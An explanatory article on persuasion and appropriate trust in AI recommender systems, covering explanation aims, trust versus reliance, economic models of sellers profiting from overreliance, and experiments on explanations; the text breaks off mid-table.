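# Persuasion and appropriate trust in AI recommender systems

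## What persuasion and appropriate trust mean in a recommender system

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks options for a user. Streaming services use one to fill the home screen, online shops to suggest a second purchase, and music and news apps to pick what comes next. A chatbot that suggests what to buy does the same in conversation. These systems help people choose from catalogues too long to read through, and they earn money for their operators. Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, describe their purposes as helping users find relevant items and raising the operator's sales or the time users spend on the service.

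We can judge a recommender system by how often users accept its suggestions, or by how well it helps them tell the suggestions that suit them from the ones that don't. Both measures can rise together, since users should accept better suggestions more often. They diverge when a technique also leads users to accept more bad suggestions, which a business may tolerate if those mistakes do it little harm.

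### How a recommender steers choice

Almost every recommender shows only a small part of the catalogue, in some order. Jesse and Jannach treat both the selection and the ordering as nudges. A nudge steers choice by changing how options are presented, without removing any option or changing its price. The textbook example is a school cafeteria that arranges its food so that students eat more of the healthy dishes. A recommender cannot avoid some steering, because every list has a first item. Ordering fits the description of a nudge, since a shopper can still scroll down to the fortieth item, but filtering an item out removes an option, which breaks the freedom-of-choice condition in one common definition of a digital nudge.

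Labels influence how people choose among the items already in view. Amazon marks some products as discounted and others as "Amazon's Choice". Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging in a 2008 book, used "nudge" only for changes that help people decide better. But Jesse and Jannach point out that the highlighted product is not always clearly the best one for the shopper. Airline websites use the same techniques to sell optional extras. It seems simplest to call the technique a "nudge" and to ask separately who benefits from it.

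A predicted rating, such as the stars that the film site MovieLens shows beside each title, can alter the experience it predicts, even though it looks like plain information. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports an experiment in which listeners used three music recommenders of differing accuracy. Before each excerpt, they saw a cue predicting whether they would like it, and afterwards they rated the music from 1 to 9. The cues changed their ratings, and the change depended on their trust in the system.

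Explanations are the short texts that accompany a suggestion, like Amazon's "Customers Who Bought This Item Also Bought". *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that explanations can persuade users to accept recommendations even when the explanations are not factual. A chatbot combines all of these means of persuasion, since it picks the options, orders them, explains them and answers objections. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) warns that a fluent, confident system may strengthen a user's agreement when the user would do better to check.

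Any of these means can carry a sponsored recommendation, which is a suggestion that earns the system's operator extra money from a seller.

### Seven aims for an explanation

Much of the vocabulary for judging these techniques comes from work on explanations. Tintarev and Masthoff's *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* lists seven aims an explanation can serve.

| Aim | What the explanation should do |
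|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system arrives at its suggestions |
| Scrutability | Give users a way to correct the system's mistakes |
| Trust | Make users more confident in the system |
| Effectiveness | Help people choose well |
| Persuasiveness | Get people to try the item or buy it |
| Efficiency | Shorten the time that a decision takes |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use |

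Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2025) still used the list in *Whom do Explanations Serve?* to sort the findings of 124 papers. They had to go back to the tasks and questions in each study, because authors often gave the same effect different names, and the field still has no accepted standard for evaluating explanations.

Persuasiveness is how much a system raises the chance that users accept its suggestions, whether or not they are good. Effectiveness is how well an explanation helps users judge an item, and researchers often measure it by whether a user's rating stays the same after trying the item. Tintarev and Masthoff warn that making explanations more persuasive may make them less effective. An explanation that mentions only an item's attractions makes even poor items more appealing, whereas an effective explanation must sometimes put the user off. In one of their experiments, some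 explanations began with a regretful note that the film belonged to a genre the user had asked to avoid, and only then named its stars. Such a note makes the film less appealing, but a person deciding what to watch could well want it.

The same authors criticize several studies for setting out to measure effectiveness but measuring something else. One recorded how often users found the first item in a conversation acceptable, which shows how fast people decide but is little evidence of how well they decide. They also discuss a measure of effectiveness proposed by other researchers, the number of suggested contacts people added to a social network. They argue that such a count generally measures persuasiveness. It can stand for effectiveness only where users already know the items, as they did in that study, because people who know their colleagues can tell a good suggestion from a bad one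 without help.

*Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality* (Balog and Radlinski, 2020), which used a different design, seems at first to show no such conflict. Balog and Radlinski paid people to recommend films to strangers and to write each explanation with one of the seven aims in mind. The recipients then scored the explanations on all seven. Scores for persuasiveness, trust and effectiveness rose and fell together. When recipients judged one film at a time, explanations written to help someone decide well even scored higher on persuasiveness (3.27 out of 4) than explanations written to persuade (2.86), though only about 30 people rated each kind.

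The result is encouraging for honest explanation because it suggests that useful information can also be attractive. It does not settle whether persuasion harms decisions, because the recipients answered while looking at the recommendation, and about half had not seen the film. Someone who has not seen a film can only predict whether an explanation will help her judge how much she will like it, and that prediction can't be checked until she has watched the film.

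### Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour

Trust appears in the list of seven as something to increase, with no mention of whether the system deserves it. Research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories had treated trust differently much earlier. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in *Human Factors*, begins with failures caused by too much trust and by too little. Pilots trusted an autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Raising trust would have helped in the paper mills but made the other two cases worse.

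Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is appropriate when it matches what the system can do, rather than exceeding it (overtrust) or falling short of it (distrust). Trust should also change noticeably when the system's ability changes, which Lee and See call resolution, and attach to particular functions and occasions, which they call specificity. A shopper with specific trust might take a shop's advice on phone cables and ignore its advice on perfume, or follow its ordinary suggestions and discount the sponsored ones.

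They also find that people base trust on three kinds of information: how the system has performed, how it works, and why it was built. The last includes whether the other party has a motive to lie. Motive matters more with a shop's recommender than with an autopilot, because autopilots fail by accident and nobody profits when they do, while the recommender serves the shop as well as the customer. A customer who knows only that its past suggestions were decent therefore lacks information she needs to trust it to the right degree.

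Reliance is the user's behaviour in following or rejecting the system's advice. Lee and See place trust partway along a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a shopper may distrust a ranking but still buy the top item because comparing the rest would take all evening.

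Recent studies support the distinction between trusting an AI and following its advice. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 298 people to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was wrong in four cases. People's trust, measured by questionnaire, correlated only weakly with how often they agreed with the AI (r = .25, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a stronger correlation, r = .425, but questionnaire scores still accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Neither study concerned shopping. Still, a company that reports high customer trust has disclosed little about how its customers act on recommendations, and nothing about whether they are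 right to act that way.

Appropriate reliance means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Overreliance means following bad advice, and underreliance means rejecting good advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure these objectively and found no agreed metric. It excluded several other studies because they recorded only overall accuracy, or how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, measures that can't show whether users could tell good advice from bad.

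### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A recommender makes 100 suggestions to a user. Seventy would suit her, and the other 30 are false positives, unsuitable items that the system recommends as suitable. She decides correctly when she accepts a suitable item or rejects a false positive. The table compares her decisions under three designs.

| Design | Good items accepted (of 70) | Bad items accepted (of 30) | Total accepted | Correct decisions (of 100) |
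|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 49 | 12 | 61 | 67 |
| Persuasive explanation | 63 | 27 | 90 | 66 |
| Informative explanation | 60 | 6 | 66 | 84 |

With no explanation (the first row), the user accepts 49 good items and rejects 18 bad ones, making 67 correct decisions. The persuasive explanation leads her to accept 14 more good items and 15 more bad ones, so acceptances rise by 29 but correct decisions fall by 1. A designer who looked only at the acceptance rate would still choose the persuasive explanation, because it produces 90 acceptances, compared with 66 for the informative one.

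The persuasive text reduces her underreliance the most. She misses 7 good items with it, compared with 10 with the informative text and 21 before. But she accepts 90% of both the good and the bad items, so her decisions no longer distinguish between them. With the informative text, she accepts 86% of the good items and 20% of the bad.

Counting correct decisions gives every mistake equal weight, but mistakes are rarely equally harmful. The persuasive design brings her 3 more good items and 21 more bad ones than the informative design. She is better off with the persuasive design if a good item helps her more than seven times as much as a bad one hurts her. Mattresses would not meet that condition, but songs on a subscription service might, because a listener can skip a dull one after ten seconds.

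The recommender's accuracy also matters. Suppose 95 of the 100 suggestions suited her and she accepted good and bad items at the same rates as before. The persuasive design would then lead to 86 correct decisions and the informative one to about 85. Pushing users to accept advice does little damage when nearly all of it is good, but a user who simply goes along with an accurate system has no protection if the advice gets worse. Raees and Papangelis would add that such a user is merely complying, and that high accuracy does not make her reliance appropriate.

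### What counts as a correct choice

The example assumes that somebody knows which 70 items suit the user. In some fields, the right answer can be checked. A biopsy can confirm or refute a diagnosis, and the data that Spillner and colleagues used recorded whether each student had graduated. There is no such record of which novels suit a reader. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer, and much the same is true of taste. Two people can be right to make opposite decisions about the same film, and the right decision for one person can change from day to day.

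This problem affects some products more than others. Tintarev and Masthoff distinguish goods that people can easily judge objectively, such as light bulbs and cameras, from goods that people need to experience personally, such as holidays and films. Researchers need a substitute for the correct answer especially for the second group.

The most common candidate is a later rating. The user says how much she expects to like an item, tries it, and rates it again. If she expected a 6 out of 7 and ends up giving a 4, she overestimated the item, which is the error one would expect from an overly persuasive text. In earlier work, Tintarev and Masthoff found that users consider overestimation less helpful than underestimation and mind it more when the purchase is expensive.

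The music experiment exposes a weakness in later ratings. If a trusted cue can change how people rate a song after hearing it, a persuasive label may pull the second rating towards the first and so look accurate. *From latent factors to language* (2025) raises a related doubt about "acceptance", which may mean that an explanation made people more likely to watch a film or that it biased their evaluation of it. A listener who enjoys a song more because a system predicted that she would seems to have lost nothing, but the persuasion is harder to defend if she paid for the song and the extra enjoyment fades.

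Regret is another stand-in, which researchers can measure by asking buyers directly, or by letting people choose an item, showing them the whole catalogue and counting how many switch. Tintarev and Masthoff describe a study that used the switching method and object that the method registers only whether people found the single best item. If people would switch in both cases, a design that leads them to a nearly ideal item scores no better than one that leads them to a terrible item. The method also ends before people use the item, so it misses disappointment that begins after delivery.

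Returned goods capture some of those disappointments, and shops already have the data. But returns probably undercount bad choices, because many people keep a mediocre toaster rather than send it back, and viewers can't return the time they spent on a film.

The remaining stand-in is the user's stated criteria. If someone asks a chatbot for a dishwasher under a certain price that fits a 45-centimetre gap, anyone can check the suggestion against the request before the purchase. Such criteria come closest to the firm answer that a diagnosis has, and they suit conversational systems, where people spell out what they want. But they cover only what the user thought to mention, so a dishwasher can meet both conditions and still be too loud for a small flat.

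## Theory: when a seller gains from advice the user should reject

A shop can profit from selling a customer something she would be better off without, depending on how much the bad sale costs the shop. A small model with invented figures makes this relationship exact.

### A model with two thresholds

Suppose an item suits the user with probability p. She gains b if it suits her and loses c if it doesn't, so accepting it brings her pb − (1 − p)c on average. She should accept when this is positive, which happens when p exceeds c/(b + c). The seller earns a margin m on every sale but loses k, through returns and lost future business, when the item doesn't suit her. Its average profit on a sale is m − (1 − p)k, so it wants her to accept when p exceeds 1 − m/k.

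Suppose b and c are both 10, m is 4 and k is 5. The user should then accept an item only if its chance p of suiting her is above 0.5, but the seller expects to profit whenever p is above 0.2. If she accepts an item with p = 0.35, she can expect to lose 3 (0.35 × 10 − 0.65 × 10) and the seller can expect to gain 0.75 (4 − 0.65 × 5). About two in three such sales are false positives, but the seller still makes money on these sales overall.

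The table shows what happens as a bad sale becomes more expensive for the seller.

| Seller's loss on a bad sale (k) | Seller wants a sale when p exceeds | Items on which seller and user disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | Everything below 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | From 0.2 to 0.5, where the seller gains from overreliance |
| 8 | 0.5 | None |
| 16 | 0.75 | From 0.5 to 0.75, where the seller would rather not sell |

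The two thresholds are equal at k = 8, and in general when k = m(1 + c/b), so a seller that only forfeits its margin on a bad sale has far too little at stake. If the user's possible gain and loss are equal, a bad sale has to cost the seller twice its margin. At k = 16, the seller is more cautious than the user. On average, an item with a 60% chance of suiting the user would gain her 2 but lose the seller 2.4, so a clothes shop that pays for returns might stop showing a dress that fits most of the people who order it.

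The same figures give the seller's profit and the user's gain for the three designs compared earlier, in which a user saw 70 good suggestions and 30 bad ones. With no explanation, the seller earns 184 and the user gains 370. The persuasive explanation raises the seller's profit to 225 but lowers the user's gain to 360. The informative explanation is best for both, at 234 and 540, because most of the extra sales from persuasion are bad ones. The persuasive explanation becomes the most profitable only if k falls below about 4.6.

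All of this assumes that the seller knows p and the user doesn't, that the price is fixed, and that neither learns anything from one purchase to the next. It also treats c as the user's loss after any refund.

### Streaming, retail, finance and medicine

A user loses little by trying a bad song or video, so her threshold for accepting a suggestion is low and most suggestions are worth a try. The service's incentives depend on how it earns money. A service funded by advertising earns money from every view, including those the viewer regrets, and one dull video rarely drives anyone away. A subscription service earns nothing directly from an extra play and has more reason to care whether the customer will want to renew.

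In retail, k depends heavily on whether customers return what they don't want. A returned sofa can cost the shop more than it would have earned on the sale, while an unwanted phone case that the customer keeps costs it almost nothing. The shop therefore has most to gain from pushing cheap goods that aren't worth the trouble of returning. The customer loses little on each one, but the losses add up over many purchases.

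Financial products combine a large c with a small k. If a poor investment costs the buyer four times what a good one brings, she should buy only if the investment has a probability above 0.8 of being good. A seller that collects its commission at once may still recommend it at any probability above 0.2, since a poor result may take ten years to appear and can look like bad luck even then. In this model, laws that make the seller repay losses from unsuitable advice work by raising k.

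The seller's loss from a bad sale, c, can be even larger in medicine. If a bad treatment does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, the patient's threshold is 0.9, and a seller with a margin of 4 would need to lose 40 on each bad sale to have the same threshold. Liability may raise a hospital's c to that level, or so far above it that the hospital withholds treatments worth trying. A website selling food supplements probably faces much less pressure from liability.

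### How training can make a system persuasive without anyone intending it

A recommender can behave as if bad sales cost the seller nothing, even if nobody at the seller has worked out these thresholds. De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach (2023) observe that academic research mostly focuses on the recommender's value to the user, on the assumption that better service will also help the organisation. Engineers often reason in the other direction and treat clicks or purchases as evidence of good service.

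A system trained in this way learns to predict which suggestions people will accept. Each acceptance counts as a success in the training data, whether the buyer loved the item or regretted it, and the system shifts towards whatever produced more acceptances. This amounts to setting k at zero. Of the three designs, this training would select the persuasive text, although the seller would earn more from the informative one. A company can therefore end up with a system that is more persuasive than is good for the company itself.

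The system's recommendations also influence the data it collects. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment on a film site in which recommendations affected viewing mainly by changing what people believed about a film. A click therefore reflects both the user's taste and the effect of being told she would like the film.

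A platform that wants only to benefit its users can go wrong for the same reason. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models such a platform, which can observe only how long users stay. The paper compares it to a party host who sees a guest finish the potato chips and refills the bowl, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away.

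Each user in the model has two decision-makers. The impulsive one continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The forward-looking one decides whether to visit at all, but it can end the session only when the impulsive one loses interest. The user's welfare is defined by the forward-looking one's preferences. A session therefore has a first phase, in which she benefits from the content, and a second, in which she keeps going after she has had enough.

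Suppose each item is worth 2 to the user until she has had enough, which takes five items on average, and the time spent on each item would be worth 1 elsewhere. The table applies Kleinberg and colleagues' formulas to these figures. Only the chance that an item makes her impulsive side want to continue changes from row to row.

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive side | Average session (items) | User's net benefit |
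|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

If a platform keeps increasing this pull, sessions double in length and then the user stops using the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform can change nothing else about its content, the setting that maximizes session length always leaves the user with no net benefit. But better content can also lengthen sessions, and then the user benefits more, so session length alone doesn't show which change has happened. When the pull and the value of each item increase together, longer sessions indicate greater benefit to the user up to some point and less benefit beyond it.

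The abrupt exit depends on the user correctly predicting how much a visit will be worth to her, including the part she can't control. A user who underestimates how strongly she will be drawn in would keep coming back even though the visits left her worse off.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models the choice between items instead of the length of a session. Each item has enrichment (its real value to the user) and temptation (its immediate appeal), and people choose the item with the highest weighted sum of the two. Suppose a user gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation 0.75. A documentary with 8 points of enrichment and 2 of temptation scores 3.5, while a clip with 1 point of enrichment and 9 of temptation scores 7. If the clip is added to a list that contains the documentary, she picks the clip, and the enrichment she gets falls from 8 to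 1. In a standard model, by contrast, an extra suggestion can't hurt because the user can ignore it.

Recommending only enriching items doesn't solve the problem, since people may not choose them. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The best recommendation depends on what the user would do otherwise. If they would gamble online, a tempting video of modest value helps them. If they would study for an exam, the same video harms them, and the platform serves them best by recommending something dull enough that they go back to studying.

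Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users and 250 items and compared their method with four simpler ones, including a recommender based on clicks. Their method gave users the most enrichment in every setting reported. The click-based recommender beat one based on ratings when the alternatives off the platform were tempting but poor, because it kept users away from them. So persuasion can help a user even when it relies on her weaknesses, provided that it keeps her from something worse.

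They also tried the method on MovieLens data and got a similar result. The ratings were real, but the dataset doesn't record which films users were shown and passed over, so the researchers simulated those choices and treated ratings as a pure measure of enrichment. The comparison shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether real viewers would end up better off.

### Intermediaries that profit from a worse match

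Many recommenders belong to intermediaries that connect customers with other firms, and an intermediary's income may depend on which firm the customer visits. Hagiu and Jullien (2007), in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, ask when an intermediary profits from sending people to the wrong place first. One of their offline examples is supermarkets that put milk and bread at the back so that shoppers pass other products on the way.

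The model has one intermediary and two stores. Each consumer prefers one of the stores but doesn't know which one, and every visit takes effort. The intermediary knows, and it chooses how often to direct consumers to their preferred store first. It collects revenue from each visit. Less accurate directions attract fewer consumers, but they lead some of those consumers to visit both stores.

Suppose a visit to the favourite store is worth 0.8 to a consumer and a visit to the other store 0.4, and the effort of a visit is spread evenly across consumers from 0 to 1. The intermediary earns 1 from each visit to a favourite store and 2 from each visit to the other. With perfect directions, 80% of consumers take part and the intermediary earns 1.60 per head. If its directions are no better than a coin toss, only 67% take part, but it earns 1.73 per head. When effort is spread evenly, coin-toss directions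 earn the intermediary the most whenever the less preferred store brings in more money per visit.

Consumers in this model know how accurate the directions are and always reach their favourite store in the end, but they spend extra effort getting there. The result therefore explains cluttered pages and sponsored listings better than it explains purchases that people regret. It also requires the intermediary to commit publicly to a level of accuracy. The 2011 journal version adds a second motive for diverting consumers, which is to influence the stores' decisions, such as their prices. Diversion can lower prices by changing the mix of customers each store receives, and this partly compensates consumers.

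Hagiu and Jullien, in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation, and Platform Competition*, find that platforms have weaker incentives to divert search when they charge a positive access fee. The fee gives a platform direct income from attracting people. This finding supports the earlier contrast between subscriptions and advertising.

*Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) comes closer to the case of the bad purchase. A monopolist sells one product to two kinds of buyer. Flexible buyers all value it equally. Picky buyers value it highly if it matches their taste and very little if it doesn't, but only the firm knows in advance whether it will match. The firm decides how often to recommend the product to picky buyers whom it won't suit.

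Suppose a product costs 75 to make and is worth 90 to flexible buyers. To picky buyers, it is worth 110 if it is a good match and 30 if it is a bad one. Half of the picky buyers are good matches. If the firm recommends the product to all the good matches and a third of the bad ones, then one in four recommendations to picky buyers is bad. A recommended product is worth 90 to them on average (0.75 × 110 + 0.25 × 30), so the firm can charge everyone 90. Each bad match who follows the recommendation pays 90 for something worth 30 to her, which is less than it cost to make.

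The picky buyers know the firm's policy and still buy. At a price of 90, they gain 20 from a good match and lose 60 from a bad one, so they buy only if the probability of a good match, p, is at least 0.75. This is exactly the reliability of the recommendations, because the firm has added bad ones until following its advice is only just worthwhile. A buyer who accepts is not being careless, but the firm knowingly makes some bad sales.

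With these figures, and a second sales channel that buyers value at 10 less, the firm inflates its recommendations if fewer than about 57% of buyers are picky. This result also depends on the firm charging picky and flexible buyers the same price. If it could charge them different prices, it would earn most by recommending honestly.

In this market, a rule that forces an intermediary to recommend only good matches produces the best possible outcome when few buyers are picky, but leaves society worse off than no rule when their share is intermediate. Peitz and Sobolev find that a regulator can avoid this failure if it can tie the required recommendations to the seller's prices, though that would be difficult in practice.

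Designers can also leave the user out of the objective. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes an auction for placing advertisements between the paragraphs of a chatbot's answer. The paper defines social welfare as the sum of the advertisers' and the platform's utilities. The design does protect the user in other ways, because the auction leaves the answer unchanged and the platform can screen every advertisement beforehand and label it. But a labelled, relevant advertisement can still promote something the user should refuse, and the auction's objective gives no weight to her loss. In the paper's survey of 48 people, 64.6% rated advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% rated them acceptable.

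### Does reputation discipline the seller?

The usual reply is that cheated customers leave. Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach (2022), in *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems*, warn that consumers may accept poor recommendations for a while but lose trust in the long run. In the two-threshold model, this loss of trust raises k.

How far reputation raises k depends on how often a bad purchase makes a customer leave. Suppose a customer will bring 40 in future profit and each bad sale costs 1 to process. If 10% of bad purchases drive her away, k is 5 and the seller still gains from overreliance. That share would have to reach 17.5% for k to be 8. A customer who doesn't notice that the item was a bad choice, or who blames herself, adds nothing to k. Reputation therefore works best for faults that show up soon after purchase and that the buyer can trace to the advice.

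*Trust dynamics and user attitudes on recommendation errors* (Pelta, Verdegay and colleagues, 2020) simulates how trust responds to mistakes. In the main experiment, 100 people decide each night whether to visit a bar that is pleasant with up to 60 guests. An unbiased recommender tells 60 randomly chosen people to go and the rest to stay at home. Each person's trust is their probability of following the advice. It rises by 0.05 after good advice. After bad advice it falls by an amount that the researchers varied.

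When a mistake counted as much as a success, everyone ended up following every recommendation, after 100 rounds on average. Every run also reached this full trust when a mistake counted up to 1.46 times as much. At 1.5 times, only 60% of runs did. Above 1.6 times, none did within 5,000 rounds, and average trust stayed below 0.4. When a mistake counted twice as much as a success, people rejected about seven in ten recommendations.

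A small change in how harshly people judge mistakes can thus turn complete acceptance into widespread rejection. Earlier work found that users mind overestimation more than underestimation, which suggests that real customers may be harsh enough to reject the advice. But the threshold near 1.5 probably comes from the size of the bar. While trust is incomplete, the bar is usually not full, so the 60 people told to go received good advice and the 40 told to stay received bad advice. Gains outweigh losses only if a mistake counts less than 60/40, or 1.5, times as much as a success.

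Reputation also works more easily in the simulation than it would in a shop. Everyone hears how full the bar was, so people learn whether the advice was good even when they ignored it. A shopper who rejects a recommended toaster never finds out what it was like. The simulated recommender also has no incentive to mislead, so people who stop trusting it are responding to ordinary errors, which doesn't help distinguish an honest adviser from a biased one.

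### Does competition?

Competition lets dissatisfied customers switch intermediaries, but intermediaries compete for sellers as well as buyers. Hagiu and Jullien sketch two extreme cases. If every store is available through every intermediary and each consumer uses only one, the intermediaries compete for consumers and give accurate directions. If each store joins only one intermediary and consumers move freely among intermediaries, the intermediaries compete for stores, and their directions can be less accurate than a monopolist's.

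In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) study a market in which a software agent compares offers from rival platforms on the user's behalf. Each platform finds an item with a true value between 0 and 1 and can freely overstate that value. Without any check on credibility, the market has an equilibrium in which every platform claims the maximum, because a platform that describes its item honestly while the others exaggerate only loses customers. The claims are then identical, so the agent chooses at random, and access to more platforms may leave the user worse off than staying with one.

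Their remedy is for the agent to keep a record for each platform. After each purchase, the agent learns the item's true value, compares it with the claim and discounts that platform's future claims. In most of the simulations, each new observation moves the discount a fifth of the way towards the latest overstatement. If a platform always claims a value of 1 for items worth 0.6, the discount is 0.08 after one purchase and about 0.36 after ten, close to the full exaggeration of 0.4. This works even if the platform never becomes honest, as long as it exaggerates consistently.

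The user learns by buying, and each purchase tests only one platform. Zheng and colleagues prove that the number of purchases she needs to be guaranteed a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. In their worst case, her original platform offers a middling item, one rival offers a perfect item, and all the others offer worthless items with the same glowing description as the perfect one. With 32 platforms and an original item worth 0.6, her first 16 purchases would be worth at most 0.1 on average.

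They also simulated markets in which the platforms learned from experience how much to exaggerate. With 16 platforms and the credibility record, users were on average 0.048 better off after 4,096 rounds, on the scale from 0 to 1, than if they had stayed with their original platform. After 64 rounds the average user was still worse off, and about a third of users were worse off even after 4,096. Without the record, users were worse off on average than if they had stayed, however many platforms there were.

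In a second set of markets built from Amazon's listings of musical instruments, using the record again worked better than taking claims at face value. But it didn't clearly beat staying with one platform. The estimated effect was between −0.016 and 0.0004 when the researchers measured value by the similarity between a product's text and the user's profile. When they used a model trained on ratings instead, users did better on average.

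These results assume that the agent works only for the user and learns the exact value to her of everything she consumes. The first assumption fails if the agent's operator takes commissions, and the second fails for most goods that people buy once. Someone who streams music every day may give the agent enough feedback to learn these values, but most people replace a mattress too rarely to use what they learned from the last one.

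### A field experiment with real customers

The theory leaves open how customers react when a firm ranks recommendations partly by profit margin. *The impact of profit incentives on the relevance of online recommendations* (Panniello, Hill and Gorgoglione, 2016) reports a randomized online field experiment on this question. An algorithm that balanced relevance with profit increased purchases and did not affect customers' trust.

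*Incorporating Profit Margins into Recommender Systems* (Panniello, Gorgoglione and colleagues, 2014), an earlier manuscript on profit-aware recommendation, reports that a profit-based algorithm earned the firm more money than one that matched only the content of items to the customer's interests. Usage and purchases stayed at the same level. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in trust between the groups, though customers who received more accurate and more varied recommendations reported more trust.

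This counts against the idea that any attention to profit drives customers away. When several items suit a customer about equally well, she loses little if she is recommended the one with the highest margin, and an algorithm that balances profit and fit can take advantage of this. In the two-threshold model, the firm then raises m without choosing items with a lower p.

The experiment gives weaker support to the claim that reputation keeps sellers honest. That claim depends on customers noticing bad advice and trusting the firm less, and an experiment in which trust didn't change can't show that they would. One would expect trust to stay the same if the recommendations stayed good, but also if they became slightly worse and nobody noticed. Purchases can't distinguish these explanations either, because a persuasive recommender increases sales in both cases. Return rates, or ratings given after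 use, for the items bought on each algorithm's recommendation would be better evidence.

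## Experiments on explanations and predicted ratings

The first experiments on explanations measured acceptance. In 2000, Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl compared 21 ways of explaining a film recommender's suggestions and asked people how likely they were to see the film. Sharma and Cosley (2013) report in *Do Social Explanations Work?* that the most persuasive design was a bar chart of the ratings that people with similar tastes had given. Telling users that the film starred a favourite actor or actress also had a strong effect, but Tintarev and Masthoff point out that it appealed to some people far more than to others.

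Five years later, Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney asked whether such explanations also help people judge an item. According to a later paper by Gedikli and colleagues, they found that charts of similar users' ratings promote items well but make it harder to tell how good the items are. Bilgic and Mooney proposed explanations based on keywords instead. They called the aims of promoting an item and helping people judge it "promotion" and "satisfaction", which are close to what later researchers call persuasiveness and effectiveness.

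### How the before-and-after method works

Bilgic and Mooney proposed a test in which the user rates an item from its explanation, tries the item and rates it again. They subtracted the second rating from the first, so an overestimate gives a positive number and an underestimate a negative one. Their items were books, which take too long to read in an experiment, so participants read online reviews instead.

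Small differences suggest an effective explanation, but averaging them can hide large errors because an overestimate of 3 points cancels an underestimate of 3 points. The table shows invented ratings out of 7 for five films and three styles of explanation.

| Film | Expected, misleading text | Expected, informative text | Expected, vague text | After watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
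| B | 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Average size of the difference | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | |

The average difference is zero for all three texts. Yet a user who relied on the misleading one would choose film C, which she would then rate 3, over film B, which she would have rated 6. Bilgic and Mooney guarded against this by also checking whether the two ratings rose and fell together. In the example, the correlation is −0.8 for the misleading text and 0.9 for the informative one. Tintarev and Masthoff also average the sizes of the differences, ignoring their signs, as in the last row.

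Average error can also make an unhelpful explanation look good. The vague text leads the user to expect a 4 every time, which doesn't help her choose, but its average error is only half that of the misleading text. A guess in the middle of a seven-point scale can never be wrong by more than 3 points. An explanation that inflates expectations can also look accurate if the system recommends only popular items, since people will rate most of those highly anyway. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore want researchers to publish the spread of ratings with any result. They also count how often people decline to predict, because those cases are left out of the average and an explanation that tells people too little can get a misleadingly good score.

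### Which errors users mind most

The method gives equally large overestimates and underestimates the same weight, but Tintarev and Masthoff (2008) found that users mind overestimates more, especially in expensive purchases. They classed light bulbs and films as cheap, and cameras and holidays as expensive. Underestimates also counted more heavily against an explanation when the product was expensive. This fits the two-threshold model, since a bad camera costs the user more than a bad film.

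Participants also tended, though less strongly, to judge errors more harshly for products that people can assess objectively than for those that are a matter of taste. One participant wrote that a wrong suggestion about a film or a holiday shouldn't count heavily against a website.

Where the error fell on the scale also mattered. On a scale from 1 to 5, users objected most to errors at the bottom, such as expecting a 1 and finding a 3, less to errors that crossed the middle, such as confusing a 2 with a 4, and least to errors at the top. Yet someone who expects a 1 and would have found a 3 probably skips the item and misses little, whereas someone who confuses a 2 with a 4 may buy an item they would otherwise have rejected. Users' opinions about helpfulness are therefore an imperfect guide to which errors harm their decisions.

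### Personal explanations

Tintarev and Masthoff ran four experiments with university students and staff to test the idea that an explanation should mention the features its reader cares about. Each participant saw one of three kinds of explanation. The plain kind described no features. For films, it might be only a statement that the film was among the top 100 in the Internet Movie Database, and for cameras it was a bar chart of review scores. The general kind described features without regard to the participant's interests, and the personal kind described features that the participant had called important. For example, a general camera explanation always gave the price, brand and type, while a personal one might give the zoom instead of the type.

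The researchers chose items at random instead of using a recommendation algorithm, so that participants would also see items that didn't suit them. In the first three experiments, participants read Amazon reviews between the two ratings. In the fourth, they watched short films of 3 to 30 minutes. The table gives the average size of the error on a seven-point scale.

| | Films, first study | Films, second study | Cameras | Short films |
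|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 46 | 33 | 47 | 48 |
| Between the ratings | Read reviews | Read reviews | Read reviews | Watched the film |
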